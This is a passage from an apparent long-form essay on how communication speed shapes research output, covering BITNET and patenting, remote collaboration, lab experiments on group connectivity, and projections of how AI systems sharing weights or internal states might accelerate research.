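Wernsdorf and colleagues counted patents that belonged to universities and had inventors within 15 miles of a campus. In the five years starting with the year of connection, the area around a connected university produced on average three more of these patents a year per million people than areas whose universities were still waiting to connect. The gap opened in the year after connection and then widened, perhaps because inventions take time or because the network became more useful as it grew.

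The gain is harder to express as a percentage. An extra 0.3 is about 34 per cent of average patenting around connected universities, but that average is low because many universities hardly patented at all. A model that estimates the proportional change directly gives a figure of about 11 per cent.

Most of the increase came from outside cities. Areas with below-median population density gained 0.58 patents per 100,000 people, compared with 0.05 in denser areas. This makes sense if researchers in big cities already had plenty of people nearby to learn from. But dividing by local population exaggerates the contrast, because the same number of extra patents gives a higher rate where fewer people live. Patenting per person was also about four times as high in the less dense areas. Relative to each group's normal output, the gain was about three times as large in the less dense areas, rather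 than nearly twelve times.

About three-quarters of the extra patents came from teams, and most of those teams included at least one person who had not patented with the others before. Nearly all the extra patents cited scientific articles, either directly or through another patent. The citations give some evidence of where the ideas came from. Around 70 per cent of the additional citations to earlier patents went to inventors near other BITNET universities, compared with about 40 per cent of citations in the year before connection.

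The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 could also have raised university patenting in the 1980s. It made it easier for American universities to own patents on government-funded research, and many of them opened offices to license inventions. Wernsdorf and colleagues found that BITNET raised patenting even at universities without such an office, though those with one gained more.

They also looked at company inventors with no university connection, who had no access to BITNET. If a local boom had caused the rise in university patents, company patents should have risen too. The estimated change in company patents was less than 1 per cent of the average. This check is limited, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that company inventors gained as many patents per person as the universities did.

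### Why middle-ranked universities gained most

New teams account for much of the rise in patents, so it helps to know who began working together. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) tests whether two universities were more likely to publish together once both had BITNET. It covers every possible pair among 270 American universities, using 16,495 papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991.

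Collaboration rose by about 40 per cent when both members of a pair had joined the network. It did not rise when only one had joined, which is consistent with e-mail being the cause. Joint papers were already rare, so the increase amounts to about one more collaborating pair each year for every 1,500 connected pairs.

Agrawal and Goldfarb then divided the universities into three equal groups by how much money they had received from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. Pairs with one university from the top group and one from the middle group increased their collaboration by 133 per cent. After the universities connected, total publications in these journals rose only in the middle group.

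The suggested explanation resembles the case for trade between countries. A leading university had grants and expensive equipment, such as lasers and robots. A middle-ranked one often could not afford to run the whole experiment but had people who could analyse the results. Once data could travel over the network, the two could divide the work. Two leading universities had less reason to do so, since each could already do most of the steps itself.

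The increase was largest when a top university was paired with a middle-ranked one less than 100 kilometres away, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. E-mail saves more time over longer distances, so distant pairs should have gained most if it only replaced meetings. Agrawal and Goldfarb think researchers first had to meet and develop an idea together, and that e-mail then made it easier to carry out the project. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the partners had once worked at the same university, often as professor and student.

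These results can't show that engineering as a whole advanced faster. The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so a middle-ranked university could publish more in them only if somebody else published less.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* by tracking the publications of 3,771 individual American life scientists between 1969 and 1993. They found no significant average effect of BITNET on how many papers the scientists wrote, but the effect differed between universities. The table shows the change after BITNET arrived, with quality measured by how often other authors cite the journals that published the papers.

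| Rank of university | Papers per year | Journal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | No clear change | 11% higher |
| 26 to 50 | 17% more | No clear change |
| Below 50 | 6% more | No clear change |

Women published about 13 per cent more after BITNET arrived, while men's output hardly changed. Ding and colleagues suggest that women were less free to move to another university, and so gained more from being able to work with people elsewhere. Scientists 9 to 14 years past their doctorates published about 16 per cent more, but the most senior scientists did not benefit.

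Anyone who tests this many groups will find a few differences by chance. The result for middle-ranked universities is more convincing than the others because it agrees with the study of engineers, which used different people and a different method.

### The internet inside firms

Companies began to adopt the internet around 1995. *From wires to partners* (Forman and van Zeebroeck, 2011) studied large American manufacturers between 1992 and 1998 and found that basic internet access had no detectable effect on patents by lone inventors or by teams at a single site. This seems at first to contradict the BITNET results.

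Joint patents between distant sites of the same company did become more common. When both sites had internet access, their chance of producing one in a given year rose by 1.7 percentage points from an average of about 7.4 per cent, an increase of 23 per cent. As with BITNET, nothing changed when only one site was connected.

Forman and van Zeebroeck conclude that the internet made it easier to coordinate distant teams, but they see little sign that access to online information made individual inventors more productive. If it had, people working alone should also have produced more patents.

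The remaining difference from BITNET probably has several causes. BITNET connected people in separate organisations who might otherwise never have worked together, whereas two sites of one company already had the same managers. By the mid-1990s many companies also had private e-mail systems, so the internet changed less for them than BITNET had for a remote university in 1983. Wernsdorf and colleagues suggest a similar reason for finding a larger effect.

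The firms also had little time to show a benefit. Only 12 per cent of the pairs of sites had internet access at both ends in 1996, rising to 58 per cent in 1998, when the data end. Around universities, the effect of BITNET was still growing four years after connection. Companies may also have moved researchers from local projects to distant ones, which would hide any gain in how much each local inventor achieved.

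### More reading within one's own field

The NSF began NSFNET in 1985 to connect five supercomputer centres, but researchers used it mostly for e-mail and sending files. Universities connected through regional networks, so a university's connection date depended largely on when its region joined, and individual researchers had little say. Goldstein (2020), in *Communication Costs in Science*, used these dates to study 108 leading American universities across 20 fields.

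After a university connected, its papers received about 0.55 more citations each, a rise of roughly 10 per cent. The number of papers did not increase. The gain falls to 4 per cent when the analysis allows each university its own long-term trend, and the universities with the lowest faculty pay had no clear gain. The estimate is also uncertain because 89 of the 108 universities connected in 1986 or 1987, and the increase in citations appeared two to three years later, when there were almost no unconnected universities left for comparison.

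Unlike Agrawal and Goldfarb, Goldstein found no increase in collaboration between universities. His sample contains only leading institutions, so it leaves out many of the middle-ranked universities where BITNET had mattered most. Many universities in the sample also already had BITNET, although allowing for this did not change his citation results.

Researchers did change whose work they cited. Once two universities were both connected, a paper from one became about 8 per cent more likely to cite the other's work in the same field and about 3 per cent less likely to cite its work in a different field.

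A network that makes every field equally easy to reach can still narrow the range of people researchers talk to, because they have limited time to read. Before the network, a physicist might have talked to the biologist down the corridor because there were few other physicists to talk to. Once physicists everywhere could be reached by e-mail, the same hours could go entirely to physics. If new technology comes from combining distant ideas, faster communication could then lead to fewer unusual combinations even as it increased the total flow of knowledge.

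In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans found that as journals put more of their issues online, authors cited newer papers and fewer different ones. He suggested that people searching online quickly find what most colleagues already think is important, while people leafing through printed volumes also come across other papers.

Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault replied in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009) that citations had become less concentrated on a few papers. Their result does not rule out the narrowing Goldstein found, because scientists could cite a wider range of papers within their own fields while citing less from other fields.

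### Publication delay after the web arrived

E-mail carries a message in seconds, but a scientist's results may still wait for a journal. Agrawal and Goldfarb put the typical time from submission to publication at about six months in the engineering journals they studied. Preprints, which researchers post online before a journal accepts them, remove most of that wait. Physicists have shared preprints through an online server since 1991.

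Fast sharing matters most when a field is moving quickly, as it was early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists put the genome of the virus online on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. If the scientists had waited six months for a journal to publish the genome, the vaccine might have come months later. But the large trial did not show that the vaccine worked until November, ten months after the genome was shared. Designing the vaccine from the published sequence took only two days of that time, so even faster communication could have saved very little more.

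The web can deliver a paper instantly, but researchers whose libraries haven't paid for it may still be unable to read it. An, Williams and Xiao (2024), in *The Cost of Knowledge*, estimate that a 1 per cent increase in a journal's price reduces citations of an economics article by 0.77 per cent within five years.

### Teams spread across cities

As communication became easier, research teams spread out. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) examined 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The average distance between co-authors of a paper grew from about 100 kilometres to nearly 1,000.

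A paper or patent counted as disruptive if its score on the disruption index was above zero. The disruptive share of papers fell from 28 per cent for teams in one city to 22 per cent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, it fell from 67 to 55 per cent.

Most of that gap came from other differences between the teams. Remote teams were more common in recent decades, for instance, when disruption scores were lower everywhere. After Lin, Frey and Wu allowed for period, field, team size and the individual authors, the share of disruptive work was 20.4 per cent for local teams and 19.5 per cent for remote teams in papers, and 58.2 and 56.5 per cent in patents. A remote team was therefore about 3 or 4 per cent less likely to produce disruptive work than a similar local one.

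Some journals print statements of what each author did, and Lin, Frey and Wu used 89,575 of these to look for a reason. Scientists who worked on both kinds of team helped to conceive the research in 63 per cent of their local projects but only 51 per cent of their remote ones. The drop was largest for junior researchers. In local teams, two authors were equally likely to develop the idea together however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33 per cent for two equally cited authors to 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other.

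This is what one would expect of tacit knowledge. An early-stage idea is hard to put into an e-mail, and a student is more likely to influence it in a conversation at the laboratory bench than in a scheduled call. Data analysis is easier to divide into tasks and send elsewhere, as the sociologist Erin Leahey pointed out in Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023).

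However, the kind of research may determine how far apart the team is. A project that extends an established method often needs specialists from several cities, while one that starts from an odd new idea may need only two people in one building. If this explains the pattern, moving everyone to the same city would not make the work more disruptive.

Another study co-written by Carl Benedikt Frey, *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), reached a different conclusion about recent years. It analysed more than ten million research teams in eleven fields from 1961 to 2020. Remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs than local teams over the whole period, but more after 2010. The University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* links the reversal to better tools, including Google Drive (2011), Zoom (2012) and Slack (2013).

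Lin, Frey and Wu found a disadvantage in every period, so the two studies disagree. Better tools could plausibly explain the more favorable result, since video calls and shared documents carry more information than BITNET's plain text did. But many other things changed after 2010, and recent papers have had less time to collect the citations that the scores depend on. Neither study randomly assigned teams to work together or apart.

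### Whether quality rose with quantity

The average university patent received about 13 per cent fewer citations after the university connected to BITNET, which suggests that the extra patents were somewhat less valuable than usual. The text of the science-based patents also became more similar to that of existing ones. Yet more than a third of the extra patents contained a word that had never appeared in an American patent before. Total citations also rose, so the extra patents had some value. E-mail probably led inventors to pursue some modest ideas they would otherwise have dropped, which lowers the average without making anyone's best work worse.

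Goldstein's results show the reverse pattern, with more citations per paper but no more papers. The research may have been better, or more people may have come across it. A network that helps scientists find papers will raise citations even if the papers are no better than before. Ding and colleagues' measure is less open to this objection because it depends on which journal accepted the paper. It improved at the top universities, where output did not rise, and stayed flat at the middle-ranked ones, where output rose.

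The same researchers therefore seldom increased both the quantity and the quality of their work. Output rose most consistently among researchers whose location or rank had kept them at the edge of their fields. For life scientists in this group, the gains were usually between 6 and 17 per cent, but Ding and colleagues could not detect a gain for life scientists as a whole.

These effects are modest for a technology that cut the time to send a message between universities from days to minutes. Many of them also depended on new partnerships, which suggests that e-mail helped more by letting researchers work with people they could not easily work with before than by delivering news faster.

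## Laboratory experiments on how often groups should communicate

Computer networks brought researchers new partners through e-mail, but may also have narrowed what they read. These two effects are hard to compare in natural experiments because nobody knows how good the best possible paper or patent would have been. In a laboratory, researchers can set a problem with a known best answer, decide who sees whose work and when, and repeat the test with new groups. Several have used such experiments to test whether people can communicate too much.

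### Why spreading good solutions can hold a group back

When people working on the same problem share answers, anyone with a poor answer can switch to a better one. But the more they copy each other, the more alike their answers become, which leaves fewer starting points for finding something better still. If a group does too little exploration, which means trying approaches that others in the group are not already using, it may settle on one good approach before finding a better one. Researchers call this premature convergence.

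How much this matters depends on the problem. On a "smooth" problem, small improvements eventually lead everyone to the best answer, so copying the leader only saves time. On a "rugged" problem, small improvements can stop short of the best answer. An aircraft designer could refine a propeller engine for years without arriving at a jet, and the first jet might perform worse than the refined propeller engine.

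David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied rugged problems with a computer simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each simulated person copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise, they changed one element of their own and kept the change if it helped. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's solution improved quickly at first, but groups whose members saw only their immediate neighbours' solutions found better ones in the long run.

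The simulated people followed a fixed rule, so the result depends on whether real people copy in the same way.

### Constant, occasional and no contact

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three a map of 25 cities and asked each person to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. This is a rugged problem because improving a route requires changing at least two legs together.

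Each person drew 17 routes for the same map, with 50 seconds for each, and learned the length of every route after drawing it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see their partners' latest routes all the time, only on rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, or never. In further trials, the computer also saved each person's best route so far, which they could reload with one click.

| Partners' routes visible | Trials ending with the best route | Different routes tried (out of 51) | Trials ending with the best route, with saving |
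|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without saving, groups with occasional contact found the best route more often than groups with constant contact. The difference is statistically significant after allowing for the difficulty of each map and people's scores in a practice test. The smaller difference between occasional contact and none could be due to chance. But people working alone found worse routes on average, while groups with occasional contact did as well on average as groups with constant contact.

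People in constant contact came close to the best route more often than people in occasional contact, but then tended to get stuck there. In 18.5 per cent of rounds, they had a route with 22 or 23 correct legs and their group had not yet found the best one, compared with 10.6 per cent for people in occasional contact. From that position, people in constant contact improved their route 2.9 per cent of the time, and people in occasional contact 8.9 per cent.

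People improved most when they saw their partners' routes after a break. Even the person with the shortest route tended to improve, because a longer route can still contain a few correct legs that the shortest one lacks. After two rounds apart, partners' routes contained more of these legs.

Saving raised the average quality of the routes but cut the number of different ones by 20 to 30 per cent, because people kept returning to their own best attempt. With saving, groups found the best route about equally often whatever contact they had. So time apart helps only if people use it to try something different. This makes the main result harder to apply to research, since scientists and engineers nearly always keep a record of their best work.

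### Two lines of invention that must meet

Most technology builds on earlier inventions, unlike drawing a route. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) designed a game in which inventions also build on earlier ones. They asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Each student had 72 trials and earned more money for a higher total score.

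The six starting ingredients belonged to two hidden families, each with ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10. Mixing all three from one family scores 48 points. Replacing the weakest of them with the best from the other family cuts the score to 28, so a player who has found one good mixture has little reason to look for the other.

Each 48-point mixture also produced a new ingredient, which began a line of invention. The line from one family led through better and better mixtures to an ingredient called A3, and the line from the other led to B3. Players had to combine A3 with B3 to get further.

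Derex and Boyd studied 24 groups of six people. In twelve groups, everyone saw after every trial what the other five had made. Derex and Boyd divided each of the other twelve groups into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials people saw only their partner's work. After that, individuals took turns visiting another pair for three trials before going back.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
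|---|---|---|
| Reached A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups scored higher early on but reached their best solution after an average of only 35 trials. In nearly 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. When all six players could see the discovery, they all ended up on the same line, and starting the other line meant giving up points. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached both ingredients and combined them, while none of the twelve fully connected groups did. With so few groups the percentages are imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

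Separated pairs didn't always follow different lines. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same one. If each pair picked a line at random, this would happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve.

The game shows that people readily abandon one line of invention when they see that another is ahead. It can't show how often this holds back real technology, because Derex and Boyd made combining the two lines a requirement of the game. Youn and colleagues' patent counts show that most inventions combine different kinds of technology, but those technologies may have developed side by side without any need to keep their inventors apart.

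### When well-connected groups do better

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found instead that groups did better when their networks spread information faster. They ran 256 experiments on the web in which groups of 16 searched a map for the spot with the highest reward. The result held even though the map had several features that should have favoured slow networks.

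Derex and Boyd attribute the conflicting results to the structure of the problems. On the map, a player could try any spot at any time, so one lucky jump could take a group out of a poor area. In the remedy game, nobody could use an ingredient until somebody had made it, so a group could not reach the advanced part of the other line in one step. If this is right, fast communication is safer when people can test any option immediately than when an option needs years of development before it becomes competitive.

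Another explanation is that people copied in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 people working on rugged problems. Slow networks did better when people copied the best performer among a few contacts, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts, provided it was better than their own. Under the second rule, a new solution spreads more slowly because several people have to adopt it first, which leaves time for exploration even in a fast network. Mason and Watts's players probably did something like this, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared.

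In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested Lazer and Friedman's rules more directly. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. A model could include any combination of 14 variables, so there were 2^14, or 16,384, possible models. Participants could add or remove one variable at a time or copy someone else's whole model. If a change made a model worse, the computer undid it.

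Brackbill and Centola ran eight pairs of groups. In one group of each pair, everyone was connected to everyone else. In the other, each person saw only their four nearest neighbours in a virtual ring. The connected group was usually well ahead after the first round, but the ring group ended with the better model in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the same kind of network would win all eight trials in only about one of every 128 repeats of the experiment. The ring groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the connected groups never did.

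People in both kinds of network explored equally often, so the ring groups did not succeed by experimenting more. Both groups in a pair began with the same models, but good models spread more slowly around the ring. Its members' models therefore stayed varied for longer, and the same number of experiments covered more possibilities. However, the computer rejected worse models, which may have made the connected groups more likely to get stuck than they would be in ordinary research, where people can accept a temporary setback.

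These experiments mostly let people see finished answers, whereas researchers also ask their contacts for advice. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups whose members could copy a contact's solution or ask contacts with different skills how to improve their own. Sparse networks did better when members mostly copied, and dense networks did better when members mostly asked for advice. The BITNET results are consistent with this, since many of the gains there came from new partnerships.

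The effects of communication may also depend on what people share. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) varied the networks of 16-person groups and found that people in tightly knit clusters gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. A research community might therefore gain from sharing data quickly, even if sharing conclusions quickly would reduce the variety of its theories.

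### How slow contact must be to preserve variety

Derex and Boyd point out that separation helps only if ideas spread between groups more slowly than the groups produce them. Otherwise each group hears about the other's first step before it has taken a different second step. Two of their partly connected groups failed in a similar way. The pairs in each group had begun on different lines, but everyone switched to one pair's line after learning from a visit that this pair was ahead.

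The chemist with the 40-day post illustrates this condition. If two laboratories each need 13 days to finish an experiment, each completes four before hearing of the other's first result. With e-mail, each can hear of that result before starting its second experiment. Slow post had drawbacks, but it gave people time to develop an idea before they had to compare it with a rival's.

The important quantity is the ratio of message speed to experiment speed. If both increased by the same factor, laboratories would take as many independent steps between messages as before. But since 1800, messages have sped up far more than experiments. The same trade-off between spread and variety appears in some trials with AI agents, which can communicate and experiment very quickly.

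However, a fast message doesn't always lead to fast copying. A laboratory that reads about a rival method within hours may need months to learn it, particularly if the method depends on tacit knowledge, and may already have bought equipment for its own approach. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, note that rivalry, language barriers and unwillingness to share can also keep groups different after they make contact. So although message delays have fallen a million-fold, e-mail has reduced the separation between research groups by much less.

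Too little contact is also harmful. A small isolated group can lose skills, as the Tasmanians did. The remedy game left out this risk because players could not forget an ingredient. In models that include both the loss of skills and the loss of variety, a moderate amount of contact works best. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the right amount also depends on how hard an idea is to learn. An idea that people can easily copy and check may develop faster in a sparse network, but a difficult technique may need a dense one because learners have to see it many times.

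### Watching instead of experimenting

In the remedy game, connected people all worked on the same line. Connected people might also experiment less, because each can wait for somebody else to take the risk. Manso and Pourbabaee (2026, first posted in 2022) analyse this free-riding mathematically in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*.

In the simplest version, two people choose between a familiar method and a new one that may be good or bad. The new method succeeds with probability β in each trial if it is good and always fails if it is bad, so one success proves that it is good. Each person sees the other's result with probability p and then chooses again.

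If the other person is also trying the method, the later benefit of trying it yourself is multiplied by

1 − pβ

The benefit of your own trial falls as p rises because, if the method is good, there is a probability pβ that you would have learned this from the other person's success anyway. With β = 0.5, the benefit falls by half as p rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose also that a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −0.5, and people give the later choice nine times as much weight as the first. If they can't see each other's results, both will try the method when they think it has more than about a 27 per cent chance of being good. If they always see each other's results, both will try it only above about 38 per cent, and between about 27 and 38 per cent one person will try it while the other watches.

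Fewer experiments don't necessarily leave people worse off, because each result reaches more of them. Manso and Pourbabaee find that in very large populations, the average person's benefit never falls as connections increase, though it can stop rising. In a small group, it can drop suddenly when a slightly better connection leads one more person to stop experimenting. People also experiment less than would be best for the group, because they ignore the value of their results to others.

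This model has only one new method to try, so it leaves out the loss of variety. The experiments, however, show little sign of free-riding. People explored equally often in Brackbill and Centola's two networks, and Mason and Watts's players explored more in faster networks. But each trial in these studies took a minute or less, while a research project can take years, so the temptation to wait for someone else's result is probably much stronger outside the laboratory.

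### From short games to real research

Volunteers in Bernstein and colleagues' study spent at most about 14 minutes on each map, and a full remedy game took roughly 36 minutes. A group of scientists has far longer to notice that it is stuck and try something else, but it may also stay stuck longer if its members have built their careers on one approach.

The volunteers also learned almost immediately how good each answer was. In research it can take years to learn which of two approaches is better, and in the meantime researchers have less reason to abandon their own approach. Good solutions therefore probably replace the alternatives more slowly in research than they did in the games.

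Payment may have had a similar effect. Most of Bernstein and colleagues' volunteers earned between $15 and $23, and Derex and Boyd's students earned about €15 on average, but both studies paid as much for a copied answer as for an original one. Scientists get little credit for repeating a discovery, and patents can prevent inventors from copying each other, so researchers have more reason than the participants did to look for something different. The games also leave out reasons researchers may have to work on the same things as others, such as grants for fashionable topics.

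Because of these differences, "every third round" can't be converted into a number of weeks that a laboratory should wait before sharing its results. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one schedule of occasional contact, so even for drawing routes, their experiment can't show whether every second or every fifth round would have worked better.

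## Why machines might outpace human research, and what could hold them back

The volunteers in those laboratory games could copy a good answer in seconds but not the skill of whoever had found it, while machines may be able to copy both. AI systems have four possible advantages over human researchers: they could think faster, work in much larger numbers, exchange more information per second, and copy what one of them has learned to all the others. Only the last two involve communication, so even if machines do outpace human research, fast communication may not be the main reason.

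### Faster thinking and more workers

Thinking 100 times faster would speed up research more than having 100 times as many researchers. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, each building on the one before, and a person needs a day for each step. A hundred people would still need 100 days, because nobody can start step 50 until step 49 is finished. One person who thought 100 times faster would finish in a day. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5 in the idea production function, 100 times as many researchers produce ideas only 10 times as fast. If the existing researchers thought 100 times faster and never had to wait for anything, they would do a year's research in less than four days.

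Machines could still gain a great deal by working in large numbers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the computers needed to train a leading AI model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second, and they expected millions of copies within a few years. But the first systems able to do AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

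More workers also can't always make up for less ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli points out that the usual growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

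### How fast people and machines exchange information

*Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) measured speech in 17 languages and found that it carries about 39 bits per second on average. The rate varies little between languages because speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to say more syllables per second.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a lower figure for human behaviour in general, about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that their method counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute the figure.

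The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Coupé and co-authors accounted for how well each syllable predicts the next, but not for how well a whole sentence predicts it. Accounting for longer context lowers the estimated information in every word, whether a person or a machine produces it.

The table uses the speech figure of 39 bits per second as its standard. An English speaker says about two and a half words a second, so a model writing ten words a second sends about four times as much. Special hardware can go much further. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) a second from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model on chips made by Cerebras, or roughly 1,900 words. The figures for the telegraph and optical fibre come from Pooley, and the range for reading from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

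| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Telegraph operator | 5 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Speech | 39 |
| AI model writing 10 words a second | about 150 |
| AI model writing 1,900 words a second | about 30,000 |
| 400-gigabit network link | 400 billion |
| Fibre-optic cable fed by a single optical chip | 1.84 quadrillion |

People can read a little faster than they can talk, but their comprehension suffers above about 45 bits per second, so a faster cable can't help one person understand another much sooner. Machines can use far more of a cable's capacity, but they use only a tiny fraction of it when they write to each other in words.

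### Hinton's argument about shared weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that machines have their greatest advantage when they communicate without words. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In a 2023 lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton described many copies of a model learning from different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and all the copies then apply the average of those changes. Every copy therefore benefits from data that only one has seen.

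People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one brain would mean nothing in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to rebuild it from them.

The difference in speed is enormous. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit link carries these in

16,000,000,000,000 / 400,000,000,000 = 40 seconds

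At 39 bits per second, somebody reading them aloud would need about 13,000 years.

However, the raw bit count overstates how much knowledge is transferred. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. On that basis, the spoken version would still take about 2,900 years. But if both machines started as copies of one model and only one has since learned something new, nearly all of those bits encode information the other already has.

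The number of bits in a message also indicates little about its value. At one bit per character, Volta's four-page letter contained perhaps 10,000 bits, less than a billionth of the number in the trillion weights, but it was enough for Carlisle to build a battery.

Weights are also useful only in a model with the same structure, and usually the same starting point, because each weight has meaning only in combination with all the others. Even then, copying one model's weights onto another erases whatever the second had learned separately. Averaging the two sets of weights avoids this, but works reliably only while the models are still similar. To pass knowledge between different kinds of model, engineers usually train one on the other's answers, which takes much longer than copying a file.

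Today's AI agents also do most of their research without changing their weights. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an agent adds to the text in its working memory during a task while its weights stay the same. Other agents can read its notes on a discovery within hours, much as human colleagues would, but they gain the discovery as a built-in skill only after their developer has trained on it, perhaps in the next model release.

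If machines could absorb each other's discoveries immediately, research might speed up greatly. In Nunn and colleagues' high-information model, a community of ten thousand would advance about 125 times as fast if nobody had to spend time catching up. That figure is an upper limit because the model leaves out the risk that identical machines will all pursue the same idea.

### Sending internal states instead of text

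Machines may be able to exchange more than words without copying their weights. As a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of numbers for each token. To write, it uses these numbers to pick one token from a list of perhaps 100,000, and that token carries at most 17 bits. The numbers used to choose it might be 4,096 values of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Several research groups have therefore tried letting models pass these numbers to each other directly.

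In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and co-authors trained a small network to translate one model's stored internal states into a form that a different model could use. On standard question-answering tests, the receiving model was roughly 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and it answered about twice as fast.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and co-authors had agents share their internal states instead of written reasoning. The agents needed no translator because they were all copies of one model. They finished about four times as fast and wrote at least 70 per cent fewer tokens.

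These gains are useful, but accuracy rose by only a few per cent in Fu and co-authors' tests, even though an internal state can contain nearly 4,000 times as many bits as the token it produces. Text apparently already carried most of what the receiving model needed for these questions. A research project is much longer than these tests, so agents might have more to tell each other that is hard to put into words. But people can't read exchanges of internal states, so mistakes are harder to trace.

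### Putting machines into the idea production function

Suppose machines suddenly raise research effort a hundredfold. In the equation from growth theory, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, knowledge that was growing at 2 per cent a year starts growing at 200 per cent. But the growth rate also depends on 1/√A, so as knowledge accumulates, each further gain becomes harder. Once there is 100 times as much knowledge, growth has fallen to 20 per cent. If effort stays at its new level, the stock of knowledge after t years is

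A = (1 + t)²

times what it was at the start. Knowledge therefore grows a hundredfold in nine years, compared with about 230 years at a steady 2 per cent. Growth returns to 2 per cent only after 99 years, when there is 10,000 times as much knowledge. This is still a slowdown in the growth rate, but it would feel like an explosion to anyone living through the first decade.

The outcome is different if new knowledge keeps increasing research effort. In models of AI research, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software. Doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so effort L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives

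dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). The growth rate therefore rises as A increases if λ + φ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is less. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, every quadrupling of software efficiency doubles the growth rate.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough that two copies can run on the same computer. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy discoveries have already been made.

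| Doubling | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months taken | Papers needed if each is 1.5 times as hard | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Discoveries get harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. An infinite number of doublings would then take eight months in total. Eth and Davidson don't expect software to improve without limit, and think physical limits would eventually slow its progress.

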